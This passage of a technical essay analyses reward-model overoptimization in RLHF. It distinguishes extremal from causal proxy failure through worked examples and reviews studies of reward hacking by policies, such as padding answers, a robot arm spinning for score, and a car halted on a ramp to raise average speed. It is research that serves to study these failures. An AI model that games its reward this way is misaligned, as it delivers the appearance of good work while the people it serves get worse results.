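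These numbers also fit the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues. In every row, the gain over n = 1 is within 0.01 of d(0.865 − 0.19d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. We should therefore expect a good fit to that formula equally in World A and World B.

Editing an answer gives different results in the two worlds. Suppose we raise l from 0 to 1 in an answer of average length and leave everything else unchanged. Its true reward falls by 0.1 in World A, because the answer is longer but no more informative, and rises by 0.5 in World B. A length of 1 is well inside the range of ordinary answers, so this edit is the working test from the previous section. By that test, the failure is causal in World A and extremal in World B.

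The test has to average over many answers because, even in World A, padding an unusually short answer raises its true reward a little. The term −0.1l² penalizes answers for being shorter than average as well as longer. Averaged over all the initial policy's answers, adding 1 to the length lowers true reward by the same 0.1 in World A and raises it by 0.5 in World B.

### A peak when neither reward changes

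World A has a built-in penalty for extreme length, which might seem to be what produces the peak. A second constructed example has no such term. Let q be the quality of an answer's content and p the amount of padding, with

- true reward = q − 0.3p
- proxy reward = q + 0.5p

Quality can't exceed 2, perhaps because the policy can produce only so much relevant content, but padding has no limit. Each unit of padding lowers the true reward by 0.3 and raises the proxy reward by 0.5, and all the weights stay constant.

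Optimization starts at q = 0 and p = 0 and moves in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest, so quality grows twice as fast as padding. When q reaches 2, p is 1, proxy reward is 2.5 and true reward is 1.7. After that, only padding can grow. At p = 3, proxy reward has risen to 3.5 and true reward has fallen to 1.1.

The peak depends on the limit on quality. Without that limit, true reward would rise by 0.68 for every unit of proxy reward indefinitely, even though padding does harm at every step. Selection gives the same slope if quality and padding are independent and normal with equal variance, which is a special case of Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula. The proxy's error, 0.8p, correlates negatively with true reward, but this dependence produces no peak until quality reaches its limit.

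Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this mechanism in general. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and any reward function is a fixed direction in that space. If the angle between the true and proxy directions is less than 90 degrees, following the proxy from the interior raises true reward at first. Eventually the path hits a face and must move along it. After that, true reward can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face.

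In the padding example, the two rewards are about 43 degrees apart and the proxy is about 27 degrees from the perpendicular to the limit on quality, so true reward can fall. It does fall because, once quality reaches its limit, only adding padding can raise the proxy, and padding lowers true reward. If padding were harmless, both angles would be 27 degrees and true reward would stay flat. But a larger angle between the rewards doesn't guarantee a fall. If true reward were q + 3p, the rewards would be 45 degrees apart, but true reward would keep rising with padding.

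True reward dropped below an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments Karwowski and colleagues ran, which used many pairs of rewards in small simulated environments, including grid worlds and randomly generated ones. They also proved that each further unit of movement along the steepest path brings no more proxy reward than the one before, and argued that this makes a fall in true reward more likely as optimization continues. These environments are much simpler than a language model, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often RLHF fails. But the geometry shows that true reward can peak and then fall even if neither reward function changes.

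A single path of this kind has a sharp corner where it meets the limit, unlike the smooth curves measured in experiments. Averaging over prompts removes the corner. Suppose the limit on quality is spread evenly from 0 to 4 across prompts, and let t be the quality the policy would have reached without a limit. Average true reward is then 0.85t − 0.125t² for t up to 4, a smooth curve that peaks at t = 3.4. It has the same quadratic form as the best-of-n formula, with t as the distance.

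### Whether a limit on quality is a change of regime

To someone who saw only the curve, the padding example would look like a change of regime, which Manheim and Garrabrant count as extremal failure. Each additional unit of proxy reward adds 0.68 units of true reward before the limit and subtracts 0.6 after it.

However, the relationship between padding and true reward is the same on both sides of the limit. Adding a unit of padding to an ordinary answer with q = 1 lowers true reward by 0.3, as it does at q = 2. Padding therefore fails the working test from the start, but improvements in quality hide the mistake until quality reaches its limit.

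The repair is another reason to describe the failure in the padding example as causal, although its curve looks extremal. If the designers correct the proxy's weight on padding to zero, optimization stops at q = 2 with no padding and a true reward of 2. They can find this correction by editing ordinary answers, without examples from beyond the limit. If the regime really changed, for example if padding helped up to one unit and did harm after that, ordinary answers with less than one unit would not reveal the problem.

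Limits can also produce a peak in the other kind of case. In the previous section's circle example, the feature the proxy rewards is valuable in itself and does harm only by crowding out something else at the boundary. That case passes the working test, so finding that a policy has reached a limit doesn't show what kind of error the reward model has.

The labels are hard to apply in other cases too. In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one reader imagined that people rate alignment research partly by who produced it, which an AI system can't change. The system's papers would need other qualities to offset their origin and still get high ratings, so they would differ from ordinary highly rated papers. The reader thought this resembled causal failure. Another reader called it extremal, because selecting for very high ratings shifts the distribution of papers.

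### Predictions that differ

The two readings predict different results when someone changes a single feature by hand. They can also differ on how fast true reward rises at first if a policy learns to change that feature directly. A peak in true reward doesn't favor either reading, and neither does a smooth curve that fits a simple formula.

Consider a policy in the two length worlds that adds the same amount of padding to every answer. In World B, where length itself matters, this works as well as selection, and true reward first rises by 0.6 per unit of length. In World A, true reward never rises at all. Its slope is zero at the start and then becomes negative:

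| Average length (= proxy reward) | Reweighting by score, either world | Direct padding, World B | Direct padding, World A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.0 |

The reweighting column shows the ideal policy under a KL penalty. In World A, this policy reaches an average length of 3 by favoring answers that are both longer and more informative, which takes 4.5 nats of KL divergence. Reaching the same length by padding every answer, without changing informativeness, would take about 7 nats. The KL penalty therefore favors the first approach, while training without the penalty provides no such incentive.

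How far real training departs from the ideal is an open question. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* cautions that gradient-based training has its own biases, so optimization is not simply conditioning on a high score. A commenter replies that in the results of Gao and colleagues, true reward rose and fell at the same relative rate under reinforcement learning as under selection, and proposes treating the two as equivalent until there is evidence otherwise.

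The set of policies that training can reach also affects the curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a small example in which a proxy overrates some rare, bad outputs. Starting from a true reward of 0.31, best-of-n reaches about 0.68 and then declines toward 0.10. With the same responses and proxy, unrestricted reweighting peaks at about 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting, while a restricted family of policies with one bounded parameter ends at 0.60. With a different proxy, which overrates an already common output, true reward falls from the start under both best-of-n and unrestricted reweighting.

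The early slope is therefore informative only if padding is easier to learn than real improvement. In the example with quality and padding, the slope was 0.68 when both were equally easy for the policy to change, the same as under selection. If padding were four times as easy to change, the slope would be 0.2, and if it were more than about 6.7 times as easy, true reward would fall from the start. An early rise doesn't rule out a causal failure, because the policy may be improving its answers while it pads them.

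Gao and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to achieve the same gold reward. A policy that partly pads its answers would behave this way in World A but not in World B. The evidence is weak because reinforcement learning later reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n, which neither world predicts, and because the policy may have changed many features at once. Interpreting the early slope would require knowing which features the policy changed and how each change alone affected true reward.

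## What scaling-law fits can identify

A single curve can't show whether proxy failure is extremal or causal, because both can produce the same conditional mean curve. But Gao and colleagues fitted many curves, varying the size of the reward model, the amount of its training data, the size of the policy and the optimization method, and tracked how α and β changed. If each coefficient depended on only one kind of failure, we could tell from these changes which kind was occurring.

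### How Gao and colleagues read the coefficients

Proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. Gold reward grew more slowly, even at the start. Gao and colleagues interpreted the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional failure.

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. expected extremal failure to account for most of β, the term that bends the curve down, so they interpreted the fall in β with reward-model size as a gain in robustness. They did not give causal failure its own coefficient. They expected it to behave like regressional failure, so it would show up in the shortfall in α.

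The team presented all this tentatively. In the forum post announcing the paper, the first author, Gao (posting as leogao), described "initial correspondences" between the coefficients and the taxonomy. A reader objected that there was no reason for the effects to separate so neatly. One of the three researchers, not necessarily Gao, largely agreed, replying that noise that meets the assumptions of their proof can be separated cleanly, but "the rest is a bit blurry." Gao and colleagues kept the regressional reading of α in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023, but left out the discussion of extremal and causal failure.

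### What the shortfall in α measures

Comparing two slopes requires both rewards to be on a common scale, but the scale of a reward model is arbitrary. In the earlier example, where noise was the proxy's only flaw, each additional point of proxy reward came with 0.8 points of true reward, a shortfall of 20%. Multiplying every proxy score by 0.8 removes the shortfall, although best-of-n still picks the same responses.

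After the experiments, Gao and colleagues divided the gold scores by their standard deviation and rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's confidence on held-out pairs as closely as possible. The second step tends to shrink a noisy proxy's scores. The remaining gap between proxy and gold scores therefore depends on both rescaling choices as well as on the noise.

The proxy's slope is also hard to determine. The proxy scores curved early on, so a straight line fitted them poorly, and when the researchers extrapolated their fits to larger KL divergences, the predictions were systematically too low. Both the slope and the shortfall therefore depend on the range of KL divergences used to measure the slope.

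It is also unclear what the noise is. The gold model labeled every pair by a fixed rule, so the labels contained no random errors. A trained proxy always gives the same response the same score, so its error is a fixed function of the text. Calling that error noise means only that it has no systematic relation to gold reward. If the error comes from a feature that does correlate with gold reward, such as length, the same shortfall counts as causal failure. Gao and colleagues were right that noise and causal failure can look alike in α, so α can't rule out causal failure.

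Under reinforcement learning, α is the fitted gold reward at a KL divergence of 1 nat, because at d = 1 the logarithm is zero and the formula reduces to R = α. It is not an initial slope, since the fitted curve is infinitely steep at d = 0. Gao and colleagues found that they could hold α constant across all sizes of reward model, which means the fitted curves for small and large reward models pass through the same point at 1 nat and separate after it. If KL divergence were measured in bits, α would be the reward at 0.69 nats, where the curves don't quite meet, so it would no longer be exactly constant.

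This fits poorly with the regressional reading. Larger reward models generally learned faster from additional comparisons, so they should be less noisy, and α should rise with size. For best-of-n, where α is an initial slope, it did change smoothly with size.

### What β measures

β is a better candidate for a measure of failure because the best-of-n curve can turn down only if β is positive. But some of the bend has nothing to do with failure. When Gao and colleagues fitted the same best-of-n form to the proxy's own scores, β was much smaller than for gold reward but the curve was still slightly concave. A proxy can't be a bad proxy for itself. That bend must come from the distribution of scores, in which very high values become scarce faster than in a normal distribution.

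Gold scores can have the same property. For all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, gold scores had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. Best-of-n on the gold reward itself would then probably fall below a straight line too. A thin upper tail can slow the rise in gold reward but can't reverse it. It therefore explains part of β but not the fall in gold reward.

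To keep causal failure out of β, we must also assume that misleading features are harmless. In the causal example that Gao and colleagues give, longer answers are neither better nor worse, so a policy that merely lengthens its answers at most flattens the curve. But if the judge dislikes padding, or if padding crowds out content, a causal mistake can bend the curve down. In the earlier padding example, the reward model's only mistake was causal, and the true reward averaged over prompts was 0.85t − 0.125t². Someone fitting that curve would find α = 0.85 and β = 0.125 and, following Gao and colleagues' interpretation, would attribute the decline mostly to extremal failure.

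The best-of-n form, fitted to data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, which is some evidence against an abrupt change of regime. At n = 1,000, half of the winners come from the top 0.07% of responses, and at n = 60,000, from about the top 0.001%. If the reward model had suddenly become much worse between those ranks on most prompts, the prediction would have failed. The decline was therefore gradual over that range, at least on average. But this result is consistent with both a reward model that misses a gentle bend and one that relies on a misleading feature.

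The reinforcement-learning form had no comparable test. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing all the data, though they did fit its coefficients to the early part of the curves and check them against the rest.

### Why a larger reward model could lower β

With the policy fixed at 1.2B parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. Under reinforcement learning, α stays constant, so β alone determines the peak, which occurs at d = exp(α/β − 1) and has a height of β·exp(α/β − 1). If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 nats to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

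The extremal explanation is that larger reward models extrapolate better. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curve, a larger network might fit the slight curvature within the training range. Its scores would then stay accurate for longer answers, and true reward would peak later.

The causal explanation is that larger reward models rely less on misleading features. A network that can't tell whether an answer is informative has to use clues such as length, and a network that can tell has less need of them. World A, where length only accompanies quality, shows the effect if the reward model also has a noisy reading of informativeness. The best weighted sum of the reading and the length gives length a weight of

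0.6v / (0.64 + v)

where v is the variance of the noise in the reading. With proxy reward p measured in standard deviations, the conditional mean curve has the form constant + ap − bp²:

| Noise variance v | Weight on length | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading at all | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.100 |
| 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.053 |
| 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.041 |

When the reward model reads answers more accurately, the linear coefficient rises, the curvature falls by more than half, and the peak moves from 3 to about 11 standard deviations of proxy reward. The model still does not extrapolate correctly, because it omits the penalty for extreme length in every row. The improvement comes entirely from relying less on a feature that does not itself improve ordinary answers. Both explanations therefore predict a smooth fall in β.

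Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this. If it holds, a change of regime becomes less plausible, because loss within the training range wouldn't predict how a reward model behaves after the regime changes. The result wouldn't distinguish a missed bend from a misleading feature, since either can raise the loss on ordinary comparisons.

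### Why the policy's size hardly moved the peak

Gao and colleagues also optimized policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters against the same 12M-parameter reward model. The larger policy wrote better answers before optimization and gained less from it. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. A 3B reward model gave similar results.

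The researchers had thought the larger policy might overoptimize sooner. They suggest that RLHF may work like Bayesian updating with the initial policy as the prior, in which case a larger policy would only model human-written answers more accurately.

For best-of-n, peaks at the same KL divergence are also at the same n, so the reward model's ranking must go wrong at roughly the same top fraction of answers from either policy. This suggests that the position of the peak depends more on the reward model than on the policy's ability to exploit it. An earlier peak for the larger policy would have been consistent with either reading, because its better answers might start closer to the edge of the training range (extremal) or because it might find misleading features sooner (causal). Neither effect was visible, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

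### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

KL divergence is a poor common scale for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, partly because it grows at different rates under the two methods. It grows roughly as log n under best-of-n, and roughly as the square of the number of steps under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, since each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

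We would expect the similar results seen at equal proxy reward if reinforcement learning, like selection, mostly makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the reward model's ranking determines the result. We still need to explain why reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and later reaches a higher peak in gold reward.

A purely extremal reading has trouble explaining the early gap, because at low proxy reward the policy's responses should still resemble the training data and extrapolation errors should be small. The causal reading explains the gap easily, since a policy that partly pads its answers would produce such a gap.

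The higher peak is harder to explain under the causal reading. If reinforcement learning differed from selection only by padding its answers, its gold reward should be lower at the same proxy reward, including at the peak. The extremal reading doesn't predict a higher peak either, unless reinforcement learning raises proxy reward through responses on which the proxy stays reliable for longer. A plausible explanation outside both readings is that reinforcement learning can frequently produce good answers that the initial policy would almost never write, even in 60,000 attempts.

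Both differences would make sense if the policy learned superficial features first and real improvements later. Checking this would require a record of how the answers changed during training. A reader of leogao's post asked whether the team had noticed any trends in the responses, and was told that they hadn't done much qualitative analysis.

At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones but the same gold reward. A reader of the post found this surprising because it means the two kinds of training produce different policies that the gold model scores equally. One guess, given in reply, was that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence and that "those extra steps do something weird."

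The extra proxy reward came with no increase in gold reward. Optimizing a misleading but harmless feature would produce this result, and so would pushing a useful feature to the point where it stops helping. The result gives clearer evidence about α. The penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward without changing the gold curve, so the gap can't depend only on how noisy the reward model is. But Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

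### Limited data as a third account

On both readings, the failure comes from the features that the reward model learned to use. The number of comparisons may matter in a more basic way. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Going over 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score after optimization, while a single pass over 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. Held-out loss was 0.684 with the repeated comparisons and 0.655 with the 8,000 different ones, compared with 0.693 for guessing. The improvement therefore came from new information rather than more training steps. However, α and β did not vary as cleanly with the amount of data as with the size of the reward model.

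Aouad and colleagues derived a rule for the amount of data from a model in which responses have no features at all. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The argument then runs as follows:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. On average, at most 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt.
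3. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is just the overall average.
4. A policy can therefore do no better than find the best of about 2pM normal draws, however the reward model was trained.

Combining this with the limit that the KL divergence K imposes gives

gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If p is 0.01, 600 comparisons support about 2.6 nats of useful optimization and a gain of at most 2.3σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the figures are 8.7 nats and 4.2σ.

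A policy can guarantee a gain within a factor of about √2 of this limit when K and the data are both large. This works if the comparisons cover every pair among √(2M) responses, because they then determine the full ranking of that set and the policy can pick the best relevant response. The gain grows at the same rate if labelers make random errors according to the Bradley–Terry model.

To test the rule, the researchers used a 70B Llama gold model and Qwen3 proxies. A 4B language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which they paired into 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased M by adding prompts, so the smallest data set, with 600 comparisons, covered only two prompts.

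They evaluated ten trained proxies in each setting on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They repeated the procedure with the optimal policy under a KL penalty, approximated by reweighting the same answers. In some runs they sampled labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them.

The table gives the share of variation that each form explains when fitted with two free parameters, in four of the ten settings:

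| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
| 4B | exact | reweighting | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, log M fitted slightly but not significantly better. The slow growth is therefore better established than its exact form. The experiment involved no policy training, since both methods choose among answers the initial model had already written.

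The theorem puts an upper limit on gold reward but does not imply that gold reward will fall. If a proxy scored every response at its expected gold reward given the data, it would give all unfamiliar responses the same average score. Past a certain point, more optimization would then leave gold reward unchanged.

A trained network instead gives each unfamiliar response its own score, which may be badly wrong. Suppose the data determine the rewards of half of all responses exactly, and the proxy rewards of the other half are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. True reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both halves. The average true reward is then 0.53 at a proxy reward of 1, 0.66 at 2, 0.33 at 3 and 0.07 at 4.

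Average true reward rises here and then falls because the reward model has too little information about half of the responses, and strong selection picks the ones it overrates most. This happens even though the model doesn't rely on any misleading feature or push a useful one too far. The mechanism alone can't take true reward below its starting level, so a run that ends below that level must have another cause.

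In a real network, limited data may also cause the other failures. A reward model trained on few comparisons may be unable to distinguish length from informativeness, or its training data may include no answer long enough to show that length stops helping.

A good fit to √(log M) doesn't establish the data account either, because extremal failure can produce the same growth. If answer lengths are normally distributed, the longest of M training answers lies roughly √(2 log M) standard deviations above the mean. If true reward rises with length and the reward model is reliable up to that length, the peak will also grow roughly as √(log M). The causal reading doesn't imply a specific rate, since the weight on a misleading feature could shrink quickly or slowly depending on how hard real quality is to detect.

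### Mistakes that the gold model shares

A reply under leogao's post lists three gaps between a reward model and what people want. The reward model is less valid outside its training distribution, it doesn't capture its training data perfectly, and the data don't perfectly reflect what people intended. A synthetic experiment leaves out the third gap, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

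This hides any misleading feature that the gold model itself rewards. Suppose a gold model in the padding example scored answers by the same formula as the proxy. Its labels would train the proxy to reward padding, and gold reward would rise for as long as proxy reward did. The experiment would then show no overoptimization, even as the answers got worse.

Some of the causal failures most important in practice are probably of this kind. If informative answers in human comparisons tend to be long, a gold model trained on those comparisons may learn to reward length. Length then passes the working test with the gold model even if it fails with human judges. The gold model's extrapolation errors are hidden in the same way, so a synthetic curve can understate both kinds of failure. Using different model families for gold and proxy, as Aouad and colleagues did, avoids mistakes caused by a shared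 architecture, but the proxy still learns the gold model's own preferences from its labels.

In the ICML version of their paper, Gao and colleagues state that the synthetic method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Their largest proxy had 3B parameters and their gold model had 6B, with the same architecture, so β may have fallen with proxy size partly because larger proxies made the same mistakes as the gold model. To separate this effect from a real gain in accuracy, researchers need a different standard, such as new human ratings or a true reward that they define themselves.

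## Experiments where the true reward is known

In a simulated robot task, researchers can write the true reward as a formula, so they know exactly which features raise it and can check whether a reward model learned the same ones. Two studies from 2022 set the pattern for these experiments, one with rewards learned from comparisons and one with flawed rewards written by hand.

### Accurate reward models, failing robots

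*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of reward models that learn the wrong features. The researchers concentrated on three tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must reach a target with its fingertip. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a patient's arm.

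For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced between 0 and 100% of its actions with random ones. This produced 324 attempts of widely varying quality, or 52,326 pairs. They used the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair and trained a small network on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then trained a new policy for a million steps, using the network's score as the reward.

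| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A low success rate could also mean that reinforcement learning had failed to find high-scoring behavior. To rule this out, the researchers scored both policies with the learned reward. In Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4. The failing policy also scored higher in the other two tasks, so the optimization had worked and the reward model was wrong.

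More comparisons helped much more in Feeding than in Reacher. Going from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher, where the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In HalfCheetah, however, where a simulated runner's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 or more comparisons.

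Tien and colleagues compared finished policies. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they did not measure how true reward changes with distance from an initial policy, so their results are much more informative about what a reward model gets wrong than about where true reward peaks.

### A spinning arm and a spoon behind the head

Tien and colleagues describe the failures in Reacher and Feeding alike as causal confusion, but the two differ in a way that matters here. In Reacher, the true reward at each moment is

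−(distance from fingertip to target) − (size of the applied torque)²

The true reward does not include joint speed. In the training data, however, moments of high joint speed had slightly higher true reward, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. The arm could reach speeds far above those in the training data, so even a small weight produced a large score.

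The formula is enough to apply the working test. If a joint turns a little faster at an ordinary speed, with position and torque unchanged, true reward stays exactly the same and the learned score rises. The failure is causal. (Joint speed does affect where the fingertip goes next, but the formula counts those later positions separately.)

The reward model also rewarded torque at one joint, when it should mostly have penalized it, and rewarded moving the fingertip in one direction even when that took it away from the target. Tien and colleagues list torque and relative position as causal features because both appear in the formula for the true reward. A reward model can still misuse a causal feature within the training range, as this one did with torque.

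In Feeding, let x be the spoon's position in centimeters along a line through the patient's mouth, with the mouth at 0 and negative numbers in front of the face. The distance part of the true reward is proportional to −|x|, but the reward model learned something closer to x. In front of the face these are the same function, so moving the spoon from 10 cm away to 5 cm away adds 5 to both. Ten centimeters behind the mouth, the true term is −10 and the learned one is +10, so the robot moved the spoon toward the mouth, past it and behind the head. Most training attempts approached from the front, so the comparisons contained little information that could distinguish x from −|x|.

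Bringing the spoon closer improves true reward throughout the region that the training data mostly cover. By the working test, this failure is extremal.

There is a case for calling the Feeding failure causal, because the true reward depends on the spoon's distance from the mouth, and signed position is only correlated with distance in the data. Moving the spoon from 5 cm in front of the mouth to 5 cm behind it would raise the learned score without changing the distance. But that move also takes the spoon out of the region the data covers well. While the spoon stays in front of the face, its signed position along the line can't change without its distance changing too. I would still call the failure extremal because of how the reward model would have to be fixed. A better reward model for Reacher can ignore joint speed, whereas one for Feeding has to keep using the spoon's position and needs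 examples from behind the head.

In Itch Scratching, the reward model made both kinds of error. It gave extra weight to the movement of two arm joints and learned signed instead of absolute distance. It never learned to recognize a scratch, which involves contact, movement from the last point of contact and limited force. Performance improved sharply once the researchers added an input that indicated a successful scratch.

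In another experiment, the reward model for Feeding could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time. As in the nail factory, the harm comes from what the proxy leaves out, so this failure also counts as extremal.

### Removing the distractors

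A distractor is an input that the true reward does not depend on. Eight of the 13 inputs in Reacher are distractors: the joint speeds, the sines and cosines of the joint angles, and the target's coordinates (only the fingertip's position relative to the target matters). Tien and colleagues removed them step by step and retrained the reward model each time. Performance improved almost linearly as the number of distractors fell and was much better with none left.

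Taken alone, the Reacher result could be explained by the smaller number of inputs, since removing any input, misleading or not, gives a policy one fewer way to raise its score. The Feeding experiment tests this explanation. The researchers removed 21 inputs there and saw no benefit, because the faulty input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. Removing distractors fixed the causal error but not the extremal one.

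The researchers also estimated how far each trained policy had moved from the reward model's training data. They used a KL divergence between the two sets of states and actions, summed over both directions, so the values aren't comparable with the distances from an initial policy in earlier sections. In Reacher, distractors made the shift much larger. In Itch Scratching, it was 18.7 with distractors and 8.6 without. In Feeding, it was smaller with distractors (4.7) than without (7.0), but when the labels contained random errors it was larger with distractors (13.2) than without (8.0).

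The larger shift probably occurs because useful features tend to have a natural limit that useless ones often lack. In Reacher, the fingertip can't get closer to the target than touching it, but the arm can nearly always spin faster. A small unjustified weight on speed therefore draws the policy toward states unlike anything in the training data. This shift followed from a causal mistake that was already present at ordinary speeds, although people often take such shifts as a sign of extremal failure. We therefore can't identify the kind of mistake just by finding that an overoptimized policy has left the training distribution.

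Held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of policy quality. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data, but further from it on the states the policies later visited. These results count against the hypothesis of Gao and colleagues that reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust, though the networks were tiny and the tasks simple.

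Tien and colleagues also tried two ways of dealing with the shift itself, and both failed. First, they subtracted a penalty for leaving the training data, estimated by a second network that was trained beforehand and frozen. The policy exploited that network too, and performance got worse. Second, they ran 50 rounds in which they sampled ten new attempts from the current policy, added comparisons involving them, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. Fresh data should have helped more if missing coverage were the whole problem, though ten attempts per round is not many.

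### Proxies written by hand

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, skipped the learning step. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated environments (highway traffic, COVID-19 restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained policies of many sizes on them. They sorted the proxies into three types:

| Type | Flaw in the proxy | Example from traffic | Proxies for which true reward fell |
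|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Right goals, wrong relative weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | A different measure of the same goal | Average speed in place of commute time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | Measurement over too small an area or period | Speed only near the merge | 1 of 1 |

In four of the five cases with a fall, it came suddenly as policies grew, which the researchers call a phase transition. The clearest example is a car joining a highway. Small policies let the car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Policies above a certain size stopped it on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then moved faster, which raised average speed, but average commute time also rose because the passengers on the ramp never arrived.

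These failures are mostly extremal. In ordinary traffic, faster driving shortens commutes, so speed passes the working test. The harm starts when a policy raises average speed in a way human drivers rarely do. Misweighted and overly narrow proxies usually reward something good but penalize too lightly the damage it does elsewhere, which Gao and colleagues would also call extremal. Ontological proxies could fit either reading, since two measures of one goal may move together because one affects the other or only because they share a cause.

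The insulin example is an ordinary extremal case. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment, and the proxy was the patient's health risk. An emergency visit cost about $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so extra insulin saved money only if it prevented at least one visit per 4,200 units or so. Larger policies reduced the risk further but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall.

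One Riverraid proxy looks more like a causal mistake, though it did not visibly reduce the true reward, which was the game score. The proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalized shooting. Destroying enemies earns points, so holding fire would by itself lower the score. Larger policies still scored well because they survived longer and passed more checkpoints. Real improvements can hide a causal mistake, as in the padding example before quality reaches its limit.

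The sudden fall occurred because larger policies found a strategy that smaller ones had not. Neither reward function changed at the threshold, so the fall does not indicate a change of regime. An abrupt drop is therefore no better evidence for the extremal reading than a smooth one. These results do not contradict the finding of Gao and colleagues that policy size hardly moved the peak. They compared two large policies at equal KL divergence, whereas Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand and did not hold KL divergence fixed.

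One of their runs comes close to the overoptimization curve. It used a Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, and true reward rose with proxy reward early in training, then fell. They also measured the correlation between the two rewards across each policy's own attempts. In most cases, it was still clearly positive for policies whose true reward had already fallen.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later used several of these environments to develop a definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. In traffic, true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to −57,400 after unrestricted optimization. In the insulin task, where they made health the true reward and used a proxy that emphasized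 cost, it fell from about −73,000 to −599,000.

The definition also covers a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. Standing there waters nothing, so this mistake is causal, while the one in the traffic experiment is mostly extremal. In both experiments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and the correlation broke down under optimization. So a broken correlation, like a shift in distribution, isn't enough to tell whether a failure is extremal or causal. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model, but they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward, and that model could be hacked as well.

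*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used preferences to correct bad proxies in the same family of tasks. In traffic and the pandemic simulation, policies could train on the corrected reward for longer without losing true reward. In the insulin task, the policies eventually got worse again, so a correction that works at one level of optimization may fail at a higher one.

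### Experiments with planted distractors

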